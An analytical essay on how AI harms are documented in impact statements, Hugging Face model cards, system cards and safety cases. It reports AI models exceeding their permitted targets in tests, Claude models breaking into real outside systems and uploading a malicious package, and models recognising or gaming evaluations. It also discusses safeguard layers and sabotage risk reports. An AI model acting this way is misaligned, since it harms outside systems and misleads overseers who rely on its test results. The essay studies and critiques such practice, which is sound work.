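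These explanations can reveal an imbalance that the paper itself would not. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical testing, answered "No" because it had discussed a benefit, less manipulation of statistical results, but no negative impacts. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) also discussed only positive impacts. It explained that its method was itself a tool for understanding neural networks, as though a useful purpose made harm unlikely. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which tests whether AI can find errors in scientific papers, said only that its authors saw no negative impact. One is easy to suggest, such as an editor rejecting sound work because the AI wrongly reported an error.

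The theory paper *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) does better. It proves mathematical limits on how certain AI models reason, and warns that someone could cite these results to certify a model as reliable for important decisions instead of testing it on the actual task. This is a specific and plausible route to harm, even though theorists can most easily claim an exemption. Four papers are too few to show which kind of answer is more common.

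Most general descriptions of impact statements still rely on evidence from the first two years. For example, *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) describes statements as often minimal and tending to emphasise benefits, but it bases this on earlier research. Authors now have more guidance and several years of examples to copy, so the balance between benefits and harms may have changed, and more recent counts would help.

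Language models make new statements harder to interpret. ICML allows authors to use them for writing if they take responsibility for the text. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) found evidence of this use in biomedicine, and AI researchers probably use these tools at least as much. A model can produce a paragraph about bias, privacy and misuse in seconds. Impact statements could therefore list more harms even if authors think about them less, and a count of harms would no longer show what the authors had imagined. Private lists of harms would have the same problem if authors used a model to write them.

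### A proposal to cite existing criticism

In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, Jessica Hullman (2024) argued that conferences were asking authors for something few could do well. Hullman, who had worked on both the 2020 and the 2021 content analyses, proposed that authors discuss impacts in the related-work section and cite existing research on the harms of similar technology. They would add their own ideas only where they thought this research had missed something.

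The proposal addresses several causes of weak statements. Authors who know little about social consequences could rely on people who study them. Authors who are reluctant to criticise their own work might find it easier to report someone else's criticism. Researchers know that reviewers may object to a missing citation, but often don't know how reviewers judge an impact statement. Many authors write the related-work section early, so some might discover a problem while they could still change the project, although Hullman was less confident about this.

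Nanayakkara, who read a draft, pointed out that impact statements assume authors are uniquely placed to comment on their own work. Someone who developed a new method may know about a weakness that no outside critic has seen. Hullman accepted that authors understand the details better, but thought their incentives and lack of training mattered more. Her proposal would probably work better for familiar harms than for new ones, which may have no earlier criticism to cite.

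A commenter on the post objected more harshly that authors rushing to meet a deadline would cite any critical paper they could find, and that everyone would soon copy the same few references, however poor or out of date. Compulsory citations could then make weak criticism look authoritative, which is worse than an empty statement that only wastes time. The commenter also wanted evidence that impact statements do any good, and suggested letting a random half of NeurIPS papers omit them and comparing the effects a year later. A year is probably too short for most research to reach the public, and papers in both groups could affect the same people if they build on the same method. It would be easier to test Hullman's narrower claim that authors write better statements with less effort when they start from published criticism.

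## Model cards and system cards

An impact statement must pass conference review, but a developer can publish a model card without anyone checking it. Researchers can compare a card's sections to see how the same people write about a model's good and bad points. Most developers on Hugging Face leave out the limitations section, but they also leave out several sections unrelated to harm, which makes the omission harder to interpret. System cards are mostly about harm, so they need a different kind of comparison.

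### Which sections developers complete

In the oldest large count, Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards that developers had posted by October 2022. They found a training section in 74.3%, a limitations section in 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. The limitations section was one of the four rarest and the uses section was not, so developers described uses more often than limitations. But the evaluation section, where developers report how well a model performs, was slightly rarer than the limitations section. We would expect the opposite if developers simply found good news easier to write about. Among the 100 most downloaded models, however, the evaluation section was more common, at 47% against 39% for limitations.

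The limitations section was also becoming less common. After adjusting for model type, Liang and colleagues estimated that its completion rate was falling by about 0.28 percentage points a week, compared with 0.07 for uses and 0.08 for evaluation. They describe this as an increasing reluctance to address limitations. But the completion rate for the section on how to start using a model was falling even faster, at 0.31 points a week, and developers have no obvious motive to omit that section, so perhaps many of the newer developers just wrote less.

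Section titles don't fully describe the contents. In the top 100 cards, 45% of the uses sections warned against malicious or unsuitable uses, so these sections aren't purely about benefits. In the same cards, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, for example that a model is not a clinical diagnostic tool. A hospital can learn from this disclaimer that it shouldn't rely on the model, but it doesn't learn what could happen to a patient if it does.

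*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded how fully 100 varied Hugging Face cards covered 11 subjects. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) ran an automated tool on 97,940 models, each downloaded more than 100 times. The tool turns a model's documentation into a bill of materials, a standard list of the model's components and properties.

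| Measurement | Sample | Harm-related content | Other content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards from 2022 | Limitations 17.4% | Training 74.3%, evaluation 15.4% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards | Safety evaluation about 65%, bias and fairness about 60% | Evaluation metrics over 90% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models in 2026 | Technical limitations 16.7%, safety-risk assessment 9.8% | Datasets 39.4% |

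The high percentages in the middle row come from a small sample, and they don't mean that documentation has improved since 2022. Mamirov and colleagues also found that developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth.

The automated tool found neither a statement of intended use nor evaluation metrics for any of the 97,940 models. This can't be right, given how many of the 100 cards contained metrics. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. We therefore can't use their figures to determine whether developers now describe uses more often than limitations.

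The tool found technical limitations for 49% of the models that named both a dataset and a research paper, but for only 7% of those that named neither. Developers who document one thing tend to document others, so a card without a limitations section often has little else in it.

### Why the risk section is hard to write

In Hugging Face's user research, uses and limitations were the two hardest sections of a model card to write, perhaps for a similar reason. A developer has to imagine what strangers will want to do with a general model, both to describe its uses and to foresee many of its harms.

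Hugging Face's published summary of the research leans more towards harm, describing the section on bias, risks and limitations as the "most challenging/longest section to write". That section ranked second both in the order in which writers tackled a card and among the sections that readers looked at first, so writers don't seem to regard it as an afterthought. However, the description combines difficulty with length, and a section can take a long time to write because there is a lot to say.

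*Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Madaio and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 developers who document generative AI models on open platforms. The developers were unsure what to document, how to evaluate and explain a model's properties, and who should do the documenting. Who should do it matters a lot on Hugging Face, where many developers adapt models that others built. A developer who adapts a model may assume that the original developer has dealt with the risks, but the original developer can't know about every adaptation.

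Lack of time is probably a smaller obstacle to writing model cards than it seems. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each, although the employee had a background in AI research and so was not a typical writer of model cards.

The experiment also gives some evidence on whether frank documentation drives users away. For one batch of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29% after the cards appeared, while downloads of similar models didn't change significantly. For the other 26 models there was no clear effect, possibly because the following weeks included the Thanksgiving holiday. These results are somewhat reassuring for developers who fear losing users, but the new cards also added instructions and other useful information,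 which could have hidden a small deterrent effect of the limitations.

### Blank templates and copied warnings

In the largest count, *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected every model card on Hugging Face in July 2024. Of 461,181 cards, 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks, limitations, bias, misuse or a similar subject. About 85% of those sections had no substantive risk content, nearly always because the developer had left the template's default text in place. The remaining 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, described at least one risk.

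Rao and colleagues compare this with the 2022 cards and report a modest decline in the share with a risk section, from 17% to 14%. The share that actually described a risk fell much more steeply. By their count, 4,179 of the 2022 cards did so, or 13%. (They give the number of 2022 cards with a risk section as 5,546 in one place and 4,546 in another. Using the higher figure would raise the share describing a risk to 16%.) Between 2022 and 2024, the number of cards that described a risk more than doubled, but the total number of cards grew fourteenfold.

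The blank risk sections may not show that developers neglect harm in particular, because a developer who uploads a model and never edits the template has probably left the section on uses blank as well. Researchers could check this by counting how many of the 52,983 cards with default text in the risk section describe what the model is for. If most of them do, developers are skipping harm in particular, but if hardly any do, the blank sections are weak evidence of the benefit-harm asymmetry.

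Of the risk sections in the cards, 96% were exact duplicates. Some copying is reasonable, because a language model keeps most of its faults after a small change, so the original warnings still apply. But a copied warning can't cover a harm that comes from the change itself. Someone who retrains a general chatbot to answer questions about medicines needs to think about overdoses, which the original developer may never have considered.

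Rao and colleagues compiled a catalogue of 2,863 distinct risks from the 2,672 cards left after removing duplicates. They used the language model GPT-4o to extract and classify the risks, then checked the results by hand. Some entries were as vague as "makes mistakes". Others were specific, such as worse performance on images with compression faults or on text in particular dialects. The specific entries mostly described inputs that cause errors, which a developer can find by testing the model. They seldom covered who the errors would hurt or whether anyone would notice them.

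### Developers' warnings and recorded incidents

Rao and colleagues then compared three collections. The first was all 37,401 mentions of risk on the cards, including copies. The second was the MIT AI Risk Repository, which contains 967 risks from frameworks that researchers and companies have published. The third was the AI Incident Database, which had 869 incidents in January 2025. They sorted everything into the same seven categories:

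| Type of harm | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical failure, bias or toxic content | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

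The top row combines two categories, and the researchers' figure there is what remains after subtracting the others.

Malicious use accounted for 22% of the incidents but only 4% of the risks developers warned about. Most of the malicious incidents involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. In one, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. One developer did list "outputs realistic faces" as a risk of a model that makes videos, but didn't describe how someone might use those faces, for example to commit fraud.

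Rao and colleagues' explanation is that these risks depend on unpredictable human behaviour, which fits the idea that harms involving strangers are harder to foresee. Misuse made up 17% of the risks researchers described, much closer to its share of the incidents. That may be because researchers have no product to defend, or because they write about AI in general, while each developer writes about one model. Misuse's share of the risks on developers' cards had roughly quadrupled from about 1% in 2022. Rao and colleagues think the likely reason is the growing number of models that handle images and sound.

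The percentage of a developer's warnings that concern one type of harm shows how much the developer emphasized it, not whether they foresaw it, so the gap between warnings and incidents may not be the blind spot that Rao and colleagues call it. If a developer foresaw all seven types of harm and listed each once, each would make up 14% of the list, whatever share of the incidents it later caused. That developer would appear to underestimate malicious use and exaggerate overreliance, despite having foreseen both. Developers who wrote ten detailed warnings about bias and one about fraud would look even worse.

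Broad categories cause the opposite error, making developers look more far-sighted than they were. For example, an incident in which a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers counts as a technical failure. A developer's note that a model can't handle texts longer than 128 tokens (short pieces of text) falls into the same category, even though whoever wrote it had not foreseen the robot incident.

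The models described in the cards also may not be the ones that caused the incidents. Most models on Hugging Face work with text, and the developer of a model that sorts Italian documents has little reason to warn about fake videos. A better test would start from an incident, identify the model involved, and read its card as it was before the incident. For many commercial products, that would mean looking outside Hugging Face.

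Classification errors are unlikely to explain the gap between 4% and 22%, since GPT-4o's categories matched a manual check in 84% of a sample of 50 risks. Copying may not explain it either. In the catalogue, which counts each distinct risk once, malicious use is also 4%, and the other main categories have the same shares as in the full count. Either copying hardly changed the mix of risks, or the paper reported one set of figures twice.

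A more serious weakness of the incident data is that contributors draw incidents from media reports, which favor some harms over others. Volunteer editors then review the submissions. A deepfake scam makes a good news story because it has a victim, a culprit and a sum of money. If the hospital's assistant gave the heart attack of the woman with diabetes a low rank, the case would probably never enter the database, because nobody would connect her long wait with the software. Discrimination visible only across thousands of decisions, or a gradual loss of skill among nurses, would be just as easy to miss. The true share of malicious use among harms could therefore be well below 22%.

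Rao and colleagues report that researchers gave social, economic and environmental harm 18% of their attention, although it accounted for only 4% of incidents. They consider this forward-looking, because such harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace. They may well be right. But if listing a harm more often than the news reports it counts as foresight, and listing it less often counts as a blind spot, then no list could ever be judged too pessimistic.

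None of the three collections includes benefits. The comparison can suggest which harms developers overlook. Developers might overlook just as many good outcomes, but nobody keeps an equivalent database of those.

### What system cards test, and where they put benefits

Readers can learn more from a system card by looking at which harms the company tested for and where the benefits appear than by counting the pages on harm, which would make any company look worried. A few cards from late 2026 can illustrate this, but they come from only two companies and so can't represent the industry.

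OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes its first 70 pages mainly to the following subjects. The lengths are approximate, based on the page where each section starts:

| Subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| Responses to harmful requests | 6 |
| Resistance to attempts to get round safeguards or plant hidden instructions | 4 |
| Health | 2 |
| Hallucinations (false statements that the model presents as fact) | 1 |
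| Alignment (whether the model acts as its developer and users intend) | 23 |
| Monitorability (whether its written reasoning reveals what it is doing) | 28 |

About four-fifths of these pages are about a model that misbehaves or hides what it is doing. Bias, job losses and energy use have no headings of their own in these sections, though the sections may still discuss them. On Hugging Face, by contrast, discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of the risks developers mentioned. The kind of document apparently has a large effect on which harms its writers cover.

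OpenAI's risk categories probably explain part of the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes "tracked categories" covering biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Each has its own tests for deciding whether a model has reached a level such as "High" or "Critical". According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and rated the larger one, Astra, High for self-improvement as well. Harms outside the tracked categories have no such levels, so OpenAI is under less pressure to measure them.

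These tests mostly measure what a model can do, which is only one of the conditions for harm. Somebody also has to want to do the harm, get past the safeguards and avoid being caught. The card covers these other conditions under "threat modeling", which means working out who could cause a harm and by what steps. Threat modeling requires a company to use its imagination, and it is the first place for an outside reader to look for missing harms.

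Much of the rest is routine. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews system cards section by section, writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that he skipped many parts that have to be there "in case something goes wrong" but look as he would expect. Repeating a known test on every new model is sensible, but a company can add fifty pages this way without having thought of any new harm.

Benefits take up fewer pages than harms but often come first. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, opens with the model's advances in coding, knowledge work, problem-solving, mathematics and science, then describes the safeguards, which are stronger in Fable. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) places a section called "Beneficial Capability Evaluations", on medicinal chemistry, genomics and other life sciences,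 before the tests for dangerous capabilities.

One of those danger tests measures how well a model predicts what a protein does. A high score would please a drug researcher, but it might also please someone trying to make a toxin. Whether the ability leads to benefit or harm depends on what people use it for, which the test doesn't measure.

Companies make the case for their models mainly in launch posts. In its post on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promises unmatched speed, accuracy and judgement on demanding professional work, and quotes praise from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test. OpenAI also presents safety as a benefit, saying that customers can trust Astra with more of their work because it is the company's best-aligned model.

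These benefits are vague too. Phrases like "professional work" and "makes mistakes" don't identify who will be better or worse off. A customer who reads only the post will still get a much more favorable impression of the model than one who reads 70 pages of safety tests. The experiments on nuclear power and food preservatives suggest that the post could also make the model seem less risky, even to people who later open the card.

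### How companies describe a clean result

The post on GPT-6 Astra also describes a new test OpenAI built after an incident involving Hugging Face. OpenAI gave a model a difficult or impossible task and recorded whether the model went beyond the targets it had permission to use. Without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permission in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

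The 0% is a big improvement on this test, but the model may have become more careful only in situations like the test, rather than in general. It may also have recognised that it was being tested. The card has a section on "metagaming", where a model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it. When a model does this, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that it will behave well in actual use.

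OpenAI's later wording is more careful than the launch post. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a note that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which alignment tests it had written after training the model, which matters because a developer can't have trained a model, even by accident, to pass a test that didn't exist yet. OpenAI deserves credit for the correction, but many customers will have seen the 0% figure without ever seeing the note.

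Comparisons with an older model can also mislead. In its safety overview, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" and as responding more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests. Suppose a new model gives dangerous answers to 2% of dangerous requests, down from 4% for the old one. It is twice as safe by that measure, but if people make ten times as many dangerous requests of it, it gives five times as many dangerous answers. Someone deciding whether to use the new model needs to know its rate of dangerous answers as well as how it compares with the old one.

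Outside testers have shown that a system can pass a safety test even when one of its safeguards is weak. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of the model, some with safeguards removed. The finished product has at least two layers of protection. The model itself should refuse dangerous requests, and separate software, called a classifier, should block those it fails to refuse. All the versions with the full safeguards refused every request for help with evading biological screening, but an early version tested without the classifiers hardly ever refused.

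If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, it would have seen every request refused and missed that one layer was responsible for almost all the refusals. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the same test, and released the model on 17 November. A new set of requests would be a stronger test of the fix, since OpenAI knew what the original test had found.

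### Transparency scores from outside

Some outside scores cover a wider range of companies. According to Mamirov and colleagues, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index uses information from developers. They built a system that relies on public documents instead. It searches the web for information about a model. Three language models then rate each item in a checklist as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the system uses the majority rating. Scoring 50 models cost less than three dollars.

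Companies such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Companies disclosed much more about some harms than others. The largest losses were on deception by the model (148 points across all 50 models), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each of these is worth 4 points per model, or 200 points in total, so the models lost about three-quarters of the available points on deception.

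I would not rely too heavily on the exact figures. For example, the text describes 23 items, but the published checklist has 36.

The weights reflect what the researchers consider important. Almost half of the total is for safety tests, critical risks and ways of reducing them, 7% is for intended uses and users, and nothing is for explaining who benefits. A high score therefore means a company has disclosed a lot about the harms on the checklist, whether or not those are the right harms to include. No item deals specifically with a model exceeding its permissions during a test, which happened several times in 2026.

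### Harm during the tests themselves

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but that a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

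The harm in this case began while the company was checking whether the system was safe, whereas assessors usually imagine harm beginning after release. The story also depends on three things happening together: a model has to be good at breaking into computers, someone has to configure the network wrongly, and the model has to keep treating its environment as a simulation after encountering signs that it is real. An assessor could list all three as separate risks without connecting them.

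The places to look for an earlier warning are Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview and its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To count as foreseeing the incidents, a warning would have to describe a test in which a model has access to a live network but acts as if nothing is real. A general remark about reckless behaviour or hacking skill wouldn't be enough. The warning would also have to be in the version that Anthropic published before the disclosures, because companies revise their cards. Anthropic corrected the April card after one day and the June card after two.

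OpenAI's experience gives a better idea of what went wrong. It built its test of whether models exceed their permission only after the Hugging Face incident, which suggests that its earlier tests had not covered this behaviour well, even if someone at the company had thought of the risk. The failure was not a rare one. If GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permission in 48% of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in ten independent attempts would have been

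0.52¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1%.

A short test would almost certainly have exposed the problem, at least with the customer safeguards switched off. But OpenAI designed the test with the incident in mind, and it is much easier to think of the right ten attempts afterwards.

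## Safety cases and the search for confirming evidence

A system card mostly reports what a developer's tests found, while a safety case uses such findings to argue that the system is safe enough to use. The writer of a safety case therefore starts with the conclusion and looks for evidence to support it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, argues that this leads people to overlook hazards. Defenders of safety cases have developed methods that make the writer look for ways the argument could fail. AI companies now publish similar arguments about their own models, and these have some of the same problems.

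### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case has a top claim. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses the example "The train is safe". The writer of a safety case divides the top claim into narrower claims until each one is specific enough to support with evidence, such as test results or maintenance records. The writer also gives an argument for why the evidence supports each claim.

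The top claim for the hospital's ranking assistant might be that it is acceptably safe for ranking emergency patients. Supporting claims might be that the assistant ranks urgent patients correctly, that nurses notice when it doesn't, and that the department can keep working if the software fails.

Each of these claims describes something going right, so together they resemble a benefit story. Hazards do appear in a safety case, but usually as things a safeguard prevents. If nobody thought of a hazard, the argument can look complete without it.

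### Leveson's objection

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Her objection has four steps:

1. People who are trying to establish a conclusion tend to look for evidence that supports it and to interpret unclear evidence in its favour.
2. The writer of a safety case is trying to establish that the system is safe.
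3. The writer will therefore tend to collect evidence of safety and miss evidence of danger.
4. The regulator reads the case as the writer has framed it, and so may adopt the writer's way of thinking instead of challenging it.

Leveson would rather have engineers set out to show that the system is unsafe, since people with that goal would look for different evidence.

The first step has good general support. For example, the national risk analysts who had taken bias training still chose biased evidence on more than a third of the questions. The second is nearly true by definition. The third is less certain, because a writer who expects a hostile reader has a reason to look for weaknesses first.

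The fourth step applies to more than safety cases. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a mailing-list exchange among safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) asked why the people who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a big problem. They may well suffer from it, since anyone who has to approve a product could hope to find it safe. But then Leveson would need to show that safety cases make the bias worse than other kinds of approval do.

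In another thread on the same list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor reported that companies present the same cases for the same equipment under both systems. The contributor saw no sign of a systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases, but this is one specialist's impression, and people are poor judges of bias in their own profession.

There is little direct experimental evidence on confirmation bias in safety cases. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have demonstrated that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. That seems too strong, because the experiments on confirmation bias mostly use other tasks, such as judging social issues or testing a simple rule, and controlled comparisons of safety cases with other methods are hard to find. Habli, Alexander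 and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as resting on false premises, such as that engineers write them only at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. They also point out that the effectiveness of most safety activities hasn't been established, so Leveson's preferred approach doesn't have a proven record either.

The missing experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could hide ten known hazards in the description of a machine, ask half of a group of engineers to argue that the machine is safe and the other half to argue that it is unsafe, and count how many hazards each half found.

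Leveson also observed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Peter Wilkinson, a consultant who reviewed her paper, called this a bold statement. The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases on their own, because people on an oil rig work above flammable gas with or without a safety case. Comparing accident rates in one industry before and after it adopted safety cases would be more informative.

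### The Nimrod

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, explained in a 2013 speech, *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, that leaking fuel had caught fire on an exposed hot pipe.

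According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote the aircraft's safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* show that it took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The writers finished in March 2005, eighteen months before the fire, but missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

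Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The 30 years were weaker evidence than they seemed. The accident depended on design flaws from three different years, 1969, 1979 and 1989, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, so the full combination had existed for only about 16 years when the writers finished. Suppose the fleet had a 5% chance of such a fire in each of those years. The chance of seeing none would have been

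0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44, or 44%.

A clean record was therefore quite likely even if the fleet's underlying rate was about one catastrophic fire every twenty years. The record also wasn't entirely clean, since Risktec mentions earlier incidents that should have been a warning.

Treating 30 years of flights as proof of safety fits Leveson's account well, but other parts of the story fit it less well. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, Haddon-Cave also blamed incompetence and cynicism, and the ministry simply accepted that BAE Systems had done the job. People who regard a document as a box to tick hardly search for evidence at all, so selective searching doesn't describe what they do.

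Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave as writing that a Nimrod safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. He didn't conclude that safety cases were a bad idea. One accident can't settle whether he or Leveson is right about the method. It also can't show how often safety cases fail, because a safety case that prevents a fire doesn't lead to a public inquiry.

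### Building doubt into the argument

The main technical reply to Leveson is to make the writer search for defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason the claim may be false, an undermining defeater is a reason the evidence may be unreliable, and an undercutting defeater is a reason the claim may not follow even if the evidence is sound.

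John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed a method called eliminative argumentation, in which the writer of a safety case becomes more confident by eliminating reasons for doubt, called defeaters. In an ordinary safety case, confidence comes from adding supporting evidence. The writer lists the defeaters of each claim, looks for evidence against each one, then asks what could be wrong with that evidence, and so on. Each line of questioning ends when no doubt is left, for example because the conclusion follows from its premises by definition. Confidence is expressed as the number of defeaters eliminated, such as two out of three, rather than as a probability.

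*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, goes further by requiring a systematic search for defeaters as well as a plain explanation of why the system meets its claims. Engineers can also write a counter-case, a full argument that the claim is false. This is close to what Leveson asks for, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Supporters say counter-cases reduce confirmation bias in practice, but they tend not to test this.

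*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the most capable AI models. The top claim has no support until the team has refuted each potential defeater or openly accepted it as a residual doubt. Since this could take a very long time, the paper proposes a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

### Three doubts about the ranking assistant

Suppose the hospital's team claims that the assistant will rank at least 95% of patients with heart attacks as urgent. For evidence, the team ran the assistant on the records of 2,000 past patients, 100 of whom had heart attacks. It ranked 97 of those 100 as urgent. The team argues that the assistant will do about as well with future patients.

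| Type of defeater | The doubt | What it would take to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The assistant may rank heart attacks without chest pain low, and the department is about to take in many more elderly patients, who have more of them | Tests on several hundred confirmed cases without chest pain, from several hospitals |
| Undermining | The hospital may have missed some heart attacks and recorded them as something else | A check on what happened to the other 1,900 patients over the following month |
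| Undercutting | Staff had time to complete the past records, but a nurse on a busy evening will enter less | Several months of running the assistant on live patients without showing anyone its rankings |

The second doubt could change the result a lot. Suppose the check finds ten more heart attacks, and the assistant had ranked only two of those patients as urgent. It would then have ranked 99 out of 110 correctly, or 90%, and missed 10% rather than 3%. The original test would have counted the low rankings of the other eight patients as correct, because the assistant had made the same mistake as the doctors.

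A team could think of all three doubts in an afternoon, but answering them would take months and require data from other hospitals. The extra work gives the team a reason to leave out a defeater it has already imagined. Under Assurance 2.0, the hospital could go ahead with the third doubt unresolved, but only if someone recorded it as a residual doubt and accepted it.

The method has a weakness that one would expect from the fault-tree experiments. If the team answers the first and third doubts but never thinks of the second, it has eliminated two defeaters out of two and the case looks finished. A team that thinks of all three but answers only the same two has eliminated two out of three, so the more imaginative team's system looks less safe.

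Teams can also inflate the count. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters. If the hospital's team added seven easy ones, such as "someone could unplug the screen", and answered them all, its count would rise from two out of three to nine out of ten, but patients would be no safer. *Defeater Cards* proposes recording why each defeater is on the list, how serious it is and why the team dismissed it, if it did. A reviewer could then see that the seven easy doubts hardly matter, but couldn't tell from the record which doubt is missing.

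Finding the missing defeaters takes the imagination of someone who didn't write the safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes workshops held to identify defeaters, and *CoDefeater* (2024) tests in two case studies whether language models can suggest them. Independent review is the older remedy, but independence isn't enough, since the Nimrod had an independent adviser too. The reviewer also needs access to the evidence. Someone who reads only the finished document can notice that nurses will enter less information on a busy evening, but needs the hospital's data to discover the ten missed heart attacks.

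### Safety arguments for AI models

Two proposals from 2024 brought safety cases into the debate about advanced AI. Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments a developer could make that a model is safe: it can't cause a catastrophe, safeguards would prevent it from causing one, it wouldn't cause one even though it could, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. Marie Buhl and colleagues argued that safety cases could be useful for companies' own decisions and for government regulation, and discussed what would have to happen before they could be used this way.

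In 2025 Buhl and other researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. It concerns a hypothetical AI research assistant that might sabotage its company's work, for instance by producing false results. Its developer would train it through debates in which another AI system points out its errors. The argument depends on four claims: that the assistant is good at these debates, that being good at them makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that its users can tolerate some errors. The researchers listed the unsolved problems in establishing each claim. Writing a safety case helped them find missing evidence, the reverse of what Leveson feared, but unlike a developer, they had no product to release.

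Anthropic, which has products to release, published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in 2025. The report argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. Anthropic published two reviews alongside it, one internal and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

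The part on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is structured as a safety case with eight numbered claims. The third is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, in which it calls such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". These are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how Anthropic trained the models the report covers, and tests of those models.

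Four modest reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of hidden misalignment starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and that each piece of evidence is three times as likely if the model is sound. The odds fall to

1/4 × (1/3)⁴ = 1/324,

a chance of about 0.3%. If the four pieces of evidence really amount to one, because a model that can hide its aims in one test can hide them everywhere, the odds are only 1 to 12, or about 8%. A defeater that links the four would therefore matter more than a defeater of any one of them.

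The seventh claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", means that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen. It depends on imagination more directly than the other claims do, and it gets about two pages. Anthropic also includes a limitations section that works like a short list of defeaters, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would undermine much of its evidence.

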